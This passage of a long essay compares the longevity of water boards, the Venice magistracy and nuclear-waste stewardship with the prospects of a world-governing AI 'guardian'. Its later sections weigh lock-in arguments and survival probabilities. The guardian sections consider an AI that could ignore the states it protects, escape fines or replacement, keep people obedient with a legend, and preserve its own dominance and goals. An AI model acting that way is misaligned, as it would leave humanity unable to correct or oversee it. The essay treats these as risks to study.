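The political scientist Elinor Ostrom proposed a more general explanation for why some shared arrangements last. She studied long-lived systems for managing resources such as irrigation water and drew up eight design principles, including clear boundaries, costs in proportion to benefits, a say for the people affected, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that rise with repeated offences. Dolfing and Snellen compared the boards' history with these principles and found that the first three fit well. They sum up these three as "benefit-pay-say", meaning that whoever benefits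 from a dyke pays for it and whoever pays has a voice.

Ostrom's principles about enforcement fit the Dutch water boards badly. She expected local monitors to deter rule-breaking using few resources, even when fines were low. In the Dutch boards, local monitors sympathised with their neighbours, and people broke the same rules year after year. In the eighteenth century, the board of Delfland started to fine the local officials who let millers pump too much water, as well as the millers. Rijnland's governors were sometimes as lax as the monitors. They granted every request for a permit to dig peat, and the digging left lakes whose waves threatened the dykes.

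Van Tielhof doubts that Ostrom's theory suits flood defence at all. Irrigators compete, because water that one farmer uses is lost to the next. Behind a dyke, one person's safety takes nothing from anyone else's, and the main problem is free riding, where people enjoy the protection without paying their share. A board couldn't punish a free rider by withdrawing the protection, because that would flood everyone.

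The boards sometimes needed help from a higher authority. In the late sixteenth century, better windmills let the millers of Schieland pump so much water into a shared outlet that their lower-lying neighbours in Delfland could not drain their land. Neither board could command the other, and the province took centuries to step in.

But outside authority worked best when it was fairly weak. In the German principalities, rulers often forced landowners to replace their separate stretches of dyke with paid maintenance from a common fund, and several of these reforms collapsed. Dutch rulers lacked the power to do this, so their officials had to bargain and offer subsidies, and the resulting reforms usually lasted because the landowners had accepted them. Van Tielhof thinks that Burgundian and Habsburg officials were better at this than those of the Dutch Republic, under which many disputes dragged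 on. In 1751 men from four villages fought at night over a minor dyke, and one of them died.

Self-interest may also help explain why the boards have lasted. Before the 2010 election, most Dutch parties wanted to abolish the boards or at least reconsider them, yet the boards survived, which Mostert attributes partly to people with an interest in keeping them. Farmers paid 6% of the boards' taxes but had 12% of the seats reserved for them, and in practice held between 17% and 38%. Many of the experts who advised governments on the boards' future had worked with the boards. In 2012, when Social Democrats chaired five of the 25 boards, their party considered putting the boards under the provinces, but its congress voted the idea down.

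Mostert also thinks the boards generally do their job well, so lobbying does not fully explain their survival. But lobbying would have helped a bad board survive too.

### When the dykes failed

In November 1421 a storm surge broke the dykes of the Grote Waard, a large polder (low land enclosed by dykes) in the south of Holland, and much of it became tidal marsh. At Christmas 1717 another flood killed more than 2,000 people in the northern province of Groningen. Van Tielhof blames the second disaster on outdated rules, which still required farmers in the coastal villages to maintain the sea dykes with their own labour, although by then the dykes protected a large part of the province.

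The worst modern flood came on the night of 31 January 1953, when the sea broke through in about 150 places in the south-west and killed 1,836 people. The Netherlands had nearly 2,670 boards at the time, and many were too small to employ technical staff. In many places the polders on the seafront paid for the dykes while those further inland paid nothing, much the same fault as in Groningen 236 years earlier. But the boards were not solely to blame, since many state-maintained dykes also broke.

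After the flood, the state took charge of repairs and built new dams across the estuaries. By the end of the 1960s it had agreed to pay the full cost of the accompanying dyke strengthening. The boards survived partly by giving up the principle that the people behind a dyke should pay for it. Giving it up was probably sensible, because some landowners already owed the boards 30% to 50% of what their land could earn in rent.

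Water boards in medieval Flanders survived despite failing badly to protect land from the sea. They were much like the Dutch boards, with a land tax and an assembly of landowners. Between the late thirteenth and late sixteenth centuries, the sea took 45 parishes in one part of the coast alone. In *Explaining deficiencies of water management in the late medieval Flemish coastal plain*, the historian Tim Soens rejects rising seas, worse storms and poor technology as the main causes, and puts much of the blame on changes in who owned the land.

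The Oude Yevene district had 41 landowners per 100 hectares in 1388 and only 14 in 1550. Many of the new owners were abbeys or citizens of Bruges, who rented the land out and lived somewhere safer. They paid most of the tax and controlled the budget, in line with "benefit-pay-say", but they treated a dyke as an investment. In the quieter district of Blankenberge, spending on water management never exceeded 10% of the rent. After a storm damaged the dykes at Gaternisse in 1565, the board quickly repaired and raised them. The largest landowners thought this too expensive, and in 1566 they forbade further emergency repairs without their approval. Some abbeys abandoned land where dykes cost too much.

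The people most likely to drown had little say, because they no longer owned the land. So giving a voice to those who pay for protection is not enough unless they also suffer when it fails.

A visible danger was not enough to keep up spending on flood protection either. The southern Low Countries had a severe storm surge about once every 18 years, but Soens (2011) found in *Floods and money* that storms disrupted Flemish spending only briefly. Over the long run, spending fell as small farmers lost their land.

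Flemish water boards still exist, more than 700 years after the first was founded. If we judged only by age, we would rate them about as highly as the Dutch ones.

### Has a merged board survived?

The 1953 flood sped up a wave of mergers that has eliminated nearly all the separate boards.

| Year | Number of boards | Average yearly fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 2,670 | |
| 1962 | 2,000 | 3% |
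| 1974 | 800 | 7% |
| 1988 | 153 | 11% |
| 1999 | 63 | 8% |
| 2014 | 24 | 6% |
| 2023 | 21 | 1.5% |

If a merger counts as the end of a water board, more than 99% of the Dutch boards ended over 70 years, and their half-life was about 10 years, the same as for companies on the North American stock markets. If a board survives as long as some successor maintains its dykes, hardly any have ended. The estimated half-life is therefore a decade or many centuries, depending on the definition.

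The second answer is more useful if what matters is whether somebody keeps the water out. A farmer whose small polder board joined a larger one in 1970 was probably safer afterwards, because the new board could afford engineers. But he had less influence over the new board than over the old one. The merged boards also have other purposes. They began treating sewage only in 1950, and by 2014 sewage charges made up 48% of their tax revenue.

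Rijnland changed only modestly in the recent mergers, which is one reason it is so often cited. It is unusual among Dutch boards, so relying on it alone would be survivorship bias.

### Romney Marsh and Venice

Bodies with similar tasks elsewhere have fared differently. On Romney Marsh, in south-east England, one corporation collected rates for sea walls and drainage from 1252 until 1932 (Romney Marsh History's *Watercourses on Romney Marsh*). It worked well enough that Parliament exempted it from the national system in 1531. An Act of 1930 then gave its duties to new drainage authorities. The corporation had done this protective work for 680 years and survived for at least 70 more after losing it, commissioning a video about the marsh's history in 2002 (Newchurch Village's *Charters, Corporation, Control and Constitution of Romney Marsh*).

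In other English marshes, the Crown appointed "commissions of sewers" to do the same job. The commission for neighbouring Walland Marsh had a mandate of only ten years, which the Crown kept renewing (British History Online). The law behind these commissions stayed essentially the same from 1427 until 1930, according to *The Custom of Romney Marsh and the Statute of Sewers of 1427*. This is encouraging for anyone who would rather give a guardian short, renewable terms than a permanent one, since expiry dates did not stop the arrangement from lasting for centuries.

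Renewal did not guarantee good work, though. In 1912 a member of Parliament raised complaints that the commissioners for New Romney had neglected the sea defences and drains, and said that most of them did not live there (Hansard's *Commissioners of Sewers (New Romney Level)*). These were only complaints, but they resemble what went wrong in Flanders.

Venice's water magistracy, the Magistrato alle Acque, traced its history back 500 years, although Italy had refounded it in 1907. In the 2000s it was supposed to oversee the building of MOSE, a set of movable barriers between the lagoon and the sea. In June 2014 police arrested the city's mayor and many others over bribes connected with the project. According to one arrest warrant, a general in the tax police had been promised €2.5 million to influence inspections and criminal investigations (ANSA's *Venice mayor arrested in flood-system graft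 scandal*, 2014). An official report found "total confusion in the roles of the controllers and the controlled", as quoted on the Venetian blog I Am Not Making This Up. Within days the government abolished the magistracy and gave its work to a regional public works office (I Am Not Making This Up).

The builders originally planned to finish the barriers in 2011 (The Art Newspaper), but the barriers first held back a high tide in October 2020, six years after the magistracy ended. So Venice was better protected after it lost its ancient magistracy, whereas Flanders lost villages even though its water boards survived.

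### What would a guardian AI share with a water board?

A guardian AI would find it much harder than a water board to show that it was working. Suppose a dyke is equally likely to be useless or to stop 99% of floods. If the area would flood about once every 18 years without protection, 50 years without a flood should make us about 94% confident that the dyke works. Now suppose a guardian AI, with the same starting odds, is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. After 50 years without the catastrophe, our confidence should rise only from 50% to 56%, because we would probably have been fine without the guardian.

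Dykes also show signs of weakness before they fail. Inspectors can see a crack or a wet patch, and every high tide is a small test. A guardian could likewise report how many weapons programmes it had stopped, but people would need a way to check those reports independently. Checking would be harder for dangers that have never occurred, since nobody would know what a near miss looked like.

Success may also make people lose interest. Average turnout in the 2008 water board elections was 23%, and it exceeded 30% only in Zeeland, the province that the 1953 flood had hit hardest. Some Dutch scholars have defended low turnout as a sign that nothing is badly wrong. That could be true, but voters who stay away because they feel safe would be slow to notice neglect.

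Protection can make people more dependent on it. Draining peat makes the land sink, so the Dutch have to keep pumping and live further below the water they hold back. Under an AI guardian, governments might similarly close their own disease-surveillance and arms-control agencies because these no longer seemed necessary.

A guardian's rules could go out of date, as those in Groningen did, and it might have no equivalent of the Habsburg officials who persuaded quarrelling landowners to agree. If it were a singleton, nobody could fine it, merge it with a better-run body or hand its work to another office. The states it protected could still have a say in its decisions, but it could ignore them unless its builders had made it want to listen.

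The safety the boards gained from having a single task would also be hard to copy. A count could leave the Rijnland board alone because it governed only dykes and ditches. Rulers would have good reason to fear or try to capture an AI guardian that could overrule them, even if its mandate were equally narrow.

An AI guardian might resemble the absentee landlords of Flanders in not sharing the danger it was guarding against, since it could survive a pandemic that killed most people. That wouldn't matter if it really cared about human lives. But a farmer behind a dyke had a reason to repair it even if he cared only about himself, and the AI would have no such reason to prevent a pandemic.

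## Who could watch over nuclear waste for ten thousand years?

American regulators don't count on anyone to guard buried nuclear waste for more than a century. They require repositories to stay safe after the guards have gone. One proposed alternative was a self-selecting committee of experts that would keep people away with ritual and legend.

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, raised the problem in a 1971 lecture that *Science* published the next year. He argued that nuclear power offered almost unlimited energy but in return required constant vigilance and institutions far more lasting than any people were used to. He called this a "Faustian bargain". *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (Weinberg, 1996), the Japanese translation of a sequel, repeats the same terms. He thought waste would be a fairly small problem as long as competent people were always there to handle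 surprises. But even a sealed salt mine might need someone to stop people from drilling into it.

Waste can outlast the arrangements for storing it. In *Pandora's Box*, the linguist Thomas Sebeok (1982) mentions a tank near Buffalo, New York, that was expected to last 40 years. It held 560,000 gallons of liquid that would be dangerous for thousands of years.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the ten-thousand-year figure in *Environmental Standards for the Management and Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (1985), largely because it was useful for comparing sites, not because waste becomes harmless by then. Over 1,000 years, computer models showed too little difference between good and bad sites, and over much longer periods the geology became hard to predict. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) explains that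 in 2004 a court rejected the figure for Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository, because it did not follow the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The replacement standard covers up to a million years, according to Environmental Protection's *Yucca Mountain Standards Cover Longer Term Exposure* (2008).

### The atomic priesthood

In 1981 the engineering company Bechtel hired Sebeok to advise a task force on how to stop future people from disturbing a repository. His report, *Communication Measures to Bridge Ten Millennia*, came out in 1984, according to Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025).

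Sebeok assumed that any language would eventually become unreadable, as Old English has for most English speakers. He therefore proposed a relay, with the first signs at the site written only for the next three generations, in modern English with pictures. The signs would include a request to rewrite the warning in about 250 years, in whatever form then worked best, and to pass the request on.

The relay would need about 40 renewals to cover 10,000 years. If each had a 90% chance of happening, the chance of all 40 happening would be about 1.5%. To raise that to 50%, each renewal would need to be about 98% reliable. The message might survive one missed renewal, since most English speakers can still read a text from the 1770s, but it probably wouldn't survive several in a row.

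Sebeok acknowledged that nobody could make future generations obey. He proposed that an "atomic priesthood" persuade them instead. This would be a commission of physicists, linguists, anthropologists, experts in radiation sickness and others, independent of government and choosing its own new members. Only the commission would know the truth about the site. Everyone else would follow a "false trail", a legend retold at a yearly ritual, and would avoid the site out of superstition. The commission might also hint at supernatural punishment for anyone who ignored its instructions.

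The atomic priesthood would choose its own members, and nobody outside it would know enough to check its work. Choosing members this way has worked well elsewhere, including at the Rijnland water board and in Benedictine abbeys, but farmers could see whether a dyke was sound, and abbeys had outside inspectors.

Critics thought it undemocratic for a small elite to deceive the public. They also feared that the priests would use their secret knowledge to gain power, as the priests do in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. The message might change too. In Walter Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, monks keep copying scientific documents for centuries after they no longer understand them. Arsen Darnay, whom Sebeok credits with an earlier version of his idea, wrote stories in which the priests come to worship plutonium and seek out its radiation.

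There was little real evidence that Sebeok's proposed priesthood would work, and novels can only suggest how it might fail. The folklore specialists he consulted knew of no precedent except the curses on some Egyptian tombs, which had not stopped the robbers. The task force left the priesthood out of its final report.

### What the expert panels expected

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) stores waste from the production of nuclear weapons about 650 metres underground, in a bed of salt in New Mexico. Before it opened, Sandia National Laboratories asked sixteen experts, working in four teams, what kinds of society might live there over the next 10,000 years, and how likely those societies were to break into the waste by accident. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) gives their estimates.

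| Team | How long control would last | Chance of accidental intrusion in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 0.1% chance that the United States keeps control throughout | About 8% |
| Washington A | Chance of active guarding halves every 25 years (three of four members) | 37% to 40% (the same three members) |
| Washington B | 80% chance of effective government control for 200 years, 33% after that | About 4%, from drilling and scientific digs |

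The fourth team, from Boston, disagreed even among themselves. Three members put the chance that someone would drill a waste-injection well into the repository at 1%, 29% and 82%. Hora and colleagues trusted these answers less than the team's others, but the range shows how little evidence the experts had.

The Southwest team's estimate of 0.1% is optimistic by historical standards. It implies a half-life of about 1,000 years for American control, compared with about 150 for ancient empires, though the team may have meant only "very unlikely". The three Washington A members were much closer to the historical record. Their half-life of 25 years is not far from the median life of a constitution, and it leaves only a 6% chance that anyone is still guarding the site after a century.

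The fourth member of Washington A thought guards were 90% likely to be there after 200 years, and that the chance would fall to zero only after 2,000. He first put the risk of intrusion at 7%, but when he worked through the possible futures and assumed no guards, his figures implied 70%. These estimates are hard to reconcile unless he expected nearly all the danger to come early, because he expected the site to be unguarded for the last 8,000 years anyway. Still, they show how much a forecast of safety can depend on how long guards are expected to last. He also thought that such long control would place a substantial burden on people and might affect their rights.

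The Southwest team attributed about three-quarters of the risk it estimated to futures in which technology declines and later recovers. In those futures, people would forget the waste and then regain the ability to drill into it. If technology kept improving, people would probably detect the waste and know how to make it harmless.

The Boston team expected more archaeological digs if the site survived as a myth than if people remembered it accurately or forgot it completely. That is a serious objection to Sebeok's plan, which would have created the myth on purpose. Two of the four teams suggested that Sandia consider leaving the site unmarked.

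*Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes how Sandia then asked thirteen other experts to design markers. One team proposed 30-foot earth banks around a group of granite pillars, with warnings in several languages and a central granite structure bearing a detailed explanation of the danger. The other team wanted to leave the centre empty, so that nobody would think it held anything valuable, and to use pictures of faces showing horror and sickness. Both teams chose cheap materials that nobody would want to steal. Unlike Sebeok, who had proposed a false trail, they wanted to describe the risk accurately, without exaggerating it to frighten people.

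The team that designed the earth banks estimated that its markers had a 60% chance of lasting 10,000 years if society had roughly today's technology. If the markers lasted, the team gave people drilling for water an 80% chance of understanding them, so the warning had a 48% chance of working overall. For a less advanced society, the estimates were 40% and 30%, or 12% overall. Members of the other team gave estimates from 5% to 95% for the chance that water drillers with today's technology would understand their markers.

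These estimates are probably too high, because each team was judging its own design. No known written message has lasted ten thousand years. The oldest clay tablets are about 5,000 years old, and scholars had to work out how to read them.

### The 100-year rule

The regulators were closer to the pessimists. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements*, a repository's operators should maintain active controls, such as guards and repairs, for as long as practicable. But in their safety calculations, they cannot count any contribution from these controls "for more than 100 years after disposal". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional requirements* set the same limit for low-level waste, counting from when the site's owner takes control.

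Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Passive institutional controls*, the EPA may accept that markers and archives make intrusion at WIPP less likely for somewhat longer, up to several hundred years, but it may never accept that they rule it out.

The 100-year limit is a rule rather than a forecast. An institution that failed at the same rate as ancient empires would have a 63% chance of lasting a century, while one with the half-life of a listed company would have a 0.1% chance. Regulators don't have to decide which comparison is better, because the repository has to be safe either way.

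For the other 9,900 years, safety depends mainly on the depth of the repository and the salt around it. The geology seems to contain the waste well, as Trauth and colleagues report that human intrusion appears to be the only credible way for radioactive material to get out. Sandia also considered physical obstacles to drilling, according to *The use of protective barriers to deter inadvertent human intrusion*. The EPA approved the repository in *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (1998).

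This approach is called passive safety because the protection continues without anyone having to act. It can still fail, but the likely result is a contaminated borehole in New Mexico, whereas an abandoned, leaking tank could contaminate a whole river. The designers reduced both the chance of a leak and the damage that would follow when the guards disappeared.

### The case for keeping watch

Not all dangerous waste is deep underground. In 2000, the National Research Council reported that 109 of 144 sites where the United States had made nuclear weapons were unlikely ever to be clean enough for unrestricted use. Somebody has to keep people from building houses or digging wells there. The council accepted the need for long-term stewardship but advised planners to assume that many of the barriers and controls would eventually fail.

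The political scientists Todd La Porte and Ann Keller asked in 1996 what would make such stewardship trustworthy. They used the term "institutional constancy" for an organisation's faithful pursuit of its original mission over many generations, even as the world changes. In their view, this takes political will, including leaders who make public commitments and outsiders who hold them to those commitments. It also takes money and skill to pass on knowledge, study long-term effects, and find and correct failures early.

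An AI guardian could meet some of these conditions more easily than any human agency, because it need not lose knowledge when staff retire. But outsiders would find it harder to hold it to its mission, especially if it were a singleton. La Porte and Keller also list what constancy would require without showing that any organisation has achieved it for thousands of years.

More recent work tries to preserve knowledge of the waste without relying on one institution. From 2011 to 2018 the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris, ran a project on records and memory. It recommended many overlapping methods, including markers, archives in several places and a short summary of each repository for the general public. If one method failed, another might still work, and future people could decide for themselves what to do with the waste.

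Finland's deep repository, Onkalo, also relies on passive safety. Posiva, the company responsible for it, has planned to seal the tunnels around 2120. In its 2012 safety studies, Posiva called the probability of accidental intrusion "impossible to define". People involved in the project have disagreed about whether to mark the site or let everyone forget it.

### Which dangers need a guard?

Nuclear waste is unusually well suited to passive safety. It stays where people put it, it becomes less radioactive over time, and hardly anyone wants to release it. The American rules deal only with accidental intrusion and assume that people who understand the warning will stop digging. A guardian AI would mostly face different dangers, such as the knowledge of how to engineer a virus, which doesn't decay, can spread anywhere in seconds, and is something some people might want to use.

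Even so, people could make some of these dangers less severe in ways that would continue to help if the guardian stopped working.

| Danger | What could still help without a guardian | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | Cleaner indoor air and widespread stocks of protective masks | New pathogens that get past these defences |
| Nuclear war | Fewer warheads and less weapons-grade material | States that decide to build more |
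| Asteroid impacts | Food stores and self-sufficient settlements away from Earth | The impact itself, unless somebody deflects the asteroid |
| A hostile superintelligent AI | Perhaps very little | Almost all of the danger |

Most of these measures need more upkeep than a bed of salt, since air filters wear out and food goes bad. But millions of households, hospitals and local governments could each maintain their own, as farmers once did with their stretches of dyke, and no single failure would remove them all. People would also have a selfish reason to maintain them.

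The last row of the table is the hardest. If people know how to build a superintelligent AI and computers are cheap, it is difficult to think of a barrier that would hold for centuries without anyone enforcing it. People could destroy the knowledge and the factories that make advanced chips, but they would lose much of what computers do for them, and somebody would still have to stop others from rebuilding them. An active guard against this danger may be unavoidable, in which case its lifespan matters a great deal.

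A version of the 100-year rule might be useful for AI guardians. Builders could run a guardian for as long as it worked well, but they would have to show that people would be reasonably safe if it disappeared after a century. A guardian under this rule would have good reason to spend its first decades making itself less necessary, by reducing stockpiles and helping cities prepare for epidemics. If the builders could not show this for some danger, they would at least know which part of their plan depended on the AI lasting longer than institutions usually do.

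The rule would also guard against the future that worried the Southwest team most. After several safe centuries under a guardian, people might forget why they needed it, while the instructions for making a weapon survived in an archive. So the guardian would need to teach each generation the truth about the dangers it was holding back. If it kept people obedient with a comforting legend, it would leave them as badly prepared as Sebeok's priesthood would have.

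## Can records of a few centuries support estimates for millions of years?

Historical records can help forecast a guardian AI's first few centuries, but they are almost useless for judging whether it could last a million years. They span about 5,000 years and include no government that ruled the whole world. For the guardian to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk of ending in any given year would have to be about 7 in 10 million, roughly 6,600 times lower than that of ancient empires.

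Even a record in which no empire ended would be too short to support estimates for millions of years. Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted 298 years on average, or about 50,000 years in total. If none of them had ended in that time, we could be 95% confident only that an empire's chance of ending in any given year was below about 6 in 100,000. At that rate, an empire would still have almost no chance of lasting a million years.

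### Which class does a guardian belong to?

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten English people but helped nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. He asked whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go there. The man belongs to both groups, and their rates support opposite answers. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

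A doctor could solve Venn's puzzle by finding records of English people with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira. This follows the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But the narrowest class for a guardian is AI systems that govern the world, and none exist. Every class with enough members for reliable statistics differs from a guardian in ways that could greatly affect lifespan. The lifespans in this table are rough.

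| Class | Typical life | How it resembles a guardian | How it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empires | 220 years | They govern people and can use force | They depend on mortal, self-interested people |
| Computer hardware | 10 years | A guardian would run on it | A guardian could replace worn-out parts |
| Large software systems | A few decades | A guardian would be one | Their owners can switch to something better |
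| Mammal species | A million years | They last by copying information | They have no purpose to preserve |

Only the lifespans of species make a million years look realistic. With a constant hazard of 1 in a million per year, a guardian would have a 37% chance of lasting that long. But a species can survive even if its members' behaviour changes a great deal over that time, whereas a guardian that stopped protecting people would have failed.

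None of these classes is clearly the right one, because we don't know which of the similarities affect survival.

### Why this choice outweighs the data

Suppose a forecaster is torn between two possibilities: a guardian has the same hazard as an empire, or it faces almost no risk at all. If the forecaster thinks they are equally likely, the chance of lasting t years is

S(t) = 0.5 × exp(−ht) + 0.5 × exp(−gt),

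where h is the empires' hazard and g is the tiny one. Published averages for the lifespans of states and empires range from 155 to 326 years. The table shows how much difference this makes if g is too small to matter over the periods listed.

| Period | Empires average 155 years | Empires average 220 years | Empires average 326 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 76% | 82% | 87% |
| 1,000 years | 50% | 51% | 52% |
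| 10,000 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The average for empires affects the forecast for the first century. It makes no difference to the forecast for 10,000 years, because an institution with an empire's hazard would almost certainly have ended by then. The forecast chance of lasting that long is therefore about 50%, the forecaster's credence, or degree of belief, that the risk is nearly nil. Two forecasters with credences of 10% and 90% would put the chance at 10% and 90%, and better data on empires would not reduce their disagreement.

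A forecaster who thinks the guardian might be as fragile as an empire or might be extremely safe should average the two chances of survival. An easy mistake is to average the two hazards instead, which gives half of 1/220, or 1/440. An institution with that hazard has about a 1 in 7 billion chance of lasting 10,000 years. That estimate would be right only if the forecaster knew the guardian to be twice as safe as an empire.

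In an intermediate case, where an AI avoids four-fifths of the hazard that empires face, it would still have only a 1 in 9,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. So nearly all of the forecast chance of lasting that long comes from the most optimistic possibility.

Over a million years, the forecast also depends on how close to zero "nearly nil" is. If g is 1 in a million per year, the forecaster's 50% chance falls to 18%. If g is 1 in 100,000 per year, it falls to about 1 in 44,000. Both hazards would seem negligible to anyone living under the guardian, and no one could use historical records to distinguish between them.

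### The case for a million years

Since the records cannot justify high confidence that the risk is close to zero, any such confidence has to rest on how an AI would work. The fullest argument of this kind is in Forethought's report on lock-in, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. They estimate that an institution run by AGI could last for millions or even trillions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

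The AIs would need to be only about as capable as people. But the builders would have to invest enough in making them stable, and the institution would have to want to keep its dominance. It could then preserve its goals with error correction, check its AIs for drift and prevent rivals from arising.

New technology has also caused change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of farming, which brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. Printing later helped spread Protestantism. Such upheavals would end at technological maturity, when no major technologies are left to invent. Even before then, a dominant institution might be so far ahead that no invention could help a weak group overtake it.

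An ageless AI would still face change from new generations of people, but MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay that this could end too. Most new minds would probably be AIs whose designers chose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's. Citizens could then sincerely support a regime because somebody had designed them to. This might make a guardian last longer, but it would be a disturbing way to protect humanity, because nobody would be inclined to object if the guardian made a mistake.

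Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue that a long history of instability is compatible with permanent stability later. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 per year, for example, the chance of entering one within 10,000 years is more than 99.99%. The fall of one empire after another would mean only that society had not yet entered such a state.

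This is a good reason to expect some permanent state, but a guardian is only one possibility. Their definition of a lock-in event also includes human extinction and a wave of space settlement that leaves independent groups too far apart to ever unite.

### How confident are its supporters?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an institution very stable if an extremely well-informed observer, after watching millions of civilisations like ours, would give it a very high probability of lasting a very long time. We could therefore be 50% confident that a guardian is very stable, a position much like the forecaster's in the example above.

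They are more confident about millions of years than about trillions. Leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could last millions of years, and they think their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. One reason for caution is that people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred of its 13 billion years.

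These figures are about whether a stable institution is possible, so we should not use them as the chance that a real guardian would be stable. Suppose we are 80% sure that such stability is possible but think the builders would have only a 25% chance of achieving it if it is. Our credence that the guardian faces almost no risk should then be 20%, as should our estimate of its chance of lasting 10,000 years. The 25% depends on politics, money and haste, and we can learn quite a lot about these from historical institutions.

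But the builders might not need to achieve everything at the start. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to become secure for a few centuries. Meanwhile, it could develop better technology and put off deciding exactly what to preserve.

### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks the founders of the United States might have started one. Some of their liberal values have lasted for 250 years, and AGI-run institutions could preserve those values for much longer if the country led the development of superintelligence.

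MacAskill doesn't estimate the risk of failure in each term, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose the first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the last, and every term carries a 10% risk of failure. It takes 17 terms to pass a million years, so the chance of lasting that long is 0.9^17, or about 17%. If the risk also halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81%.

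| Risk in the first term | Chance of lasting a million years if the risk stays the same each term | Chance of lasting indefinitely if the risk halves each term |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 98% |
| 10% | 17% | 81% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 51% |

A guardian with a 30% risk of failing in its first decade is far more fragile than an empire, but if that risk halves every decade, the guardian has about an even chance of lasting for ever. Anyone who believed in escape velocity would therefore want to put most of their effort into the first few decades, when the risk is highest.

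But the yearly hazard has to fall extremely fast. Each time the risk per term halves and the term length doubles, the yearly hazard drops to a quarter. In the example that starts at 10%, it falls from about 1% in the first decade to about 2 in a trillion by the seventeenth term. That is thousands of times lower than the yearly chance of an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) show in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that something has a chance of lasting for ever only if, roughly, all its future yearly risks add up to a finite total. If the hazard at age t is proportional to 1/t^α, the total is finite only when α is greater than 1. A guardian with a constant 10% risk per term corresponds to α = 1, so it would certainly fail eventually, though perhaps not for a very long time.

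Backup copies can make the total finite. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that if copies fail independently, their number needs to grow only with the logarithm of time. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, and the guardian quickly replaces any it loses. Suppose also that it keeps two copies from its hundredth year, three from its thousandth, four from its ten-thousandth and so on. From its hundredth year onwards, it would have about a 90% chance of never losing them all.

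However, Sandberg and Armstrong expect that risks that affect every copy at once would dominate in practice. If such a risk never falls towards zero, nothing can last forever. In the example with an 81% chance, adding a constant yearly risk of this kind of 1 in 100,000 would cut the chance of lasting a million years to about 1 in 27,000.

Rulers have often tried to make their power or values permanent. MacAskill illustrates how common such attempts are with Mary I of England, who had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and Elizabeth I, who outlawed the Mass a few years later. Elizabeth's attempt also undid Mary's, which suggests that a few years in power do not reliably lead to many more.

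MacAskill answers that past rulers died and could not control the values of the next generation, whereas AGI could remove both limits. This deals with Mary's problem well, but it doesn't show that the risk would keep halving after the familiar problems were gone, and history gives little reason to expect that. The risk to Roman emperors fell during their reigns, but listed companies do not become safer with age, and states seem to become more fragile.

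### Causes of failure that nobody has listed

In 1900 no list of threats to civilisation would have included nuclear war. Fifty years later it would have been near the top.

Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, tries to put a number on that new danger. The paper's model multiplies the yearly rate of nuclear close calls by the chance that a close call leads to a nuclear exchange:

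hazard = N / (αT) × p.

Here N is the number of recorded close calls, T is the number of years, α is the share of close calls that appear in the records, and p is the chance that a close call escalates. Alfano counts seven close calls in the 41 years from 1950 to 1991, including the Cuban Missile Crisis and a 1983 false alarm in a Soviet warning system.

| Scenario | Share of close calls recorded | Chance that one escalates | Yearly hazard | Median time to a nuclear exchange |
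|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 60% | 0.4% | 0.11% | 609 years |
| Moderate | 50% | 1.1% | 0.38% | 184 years |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 3% | 1.55% | 45 years |

In the moderate scenario, the yearly risk of a nuclear exchange is close to the 0.45% yearly risk that an ancient empire would end from any cause. If that is roughly right, a single technology created a danger comparable to all the old ones combined, after nearly 5,000 years without that technology. Someone who extrapolated from the earlier record would have missed this danger.

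Alfano stresses that the work is "scenario analysis" and not a statistical estimate. All three scenarios use the same seven close calls, and the pessimistic hazard is about 14 times the optimistic one only because Alfano assumes different values for α and p. No close call has escalated, so nobody can observe how often they do. When Alfano allows for uncertainty within the moderate scenario, the median survival time is 161 years, with a 90% range from 11 to 2,181 years.

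Survivorship bias may make the danger look smaller than it was, because if a close call had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be here to record it. The hazard also seems to have changed within one lifetime. Alfano found only one qualifying close call between 1992 and 2020, and assumes that the risk fell substantially after the Cold War.

This model covers one known danger and uses documented incidents. A million-year forecast for a guardian has to cover every danger, including unknown ones, and has no incidents to work from. The escape-velocity calculation above is therefore even more clearly a scenario. It shows what would follow from a 10% risk that halves each term, but gives no reason to think those numbers are right.

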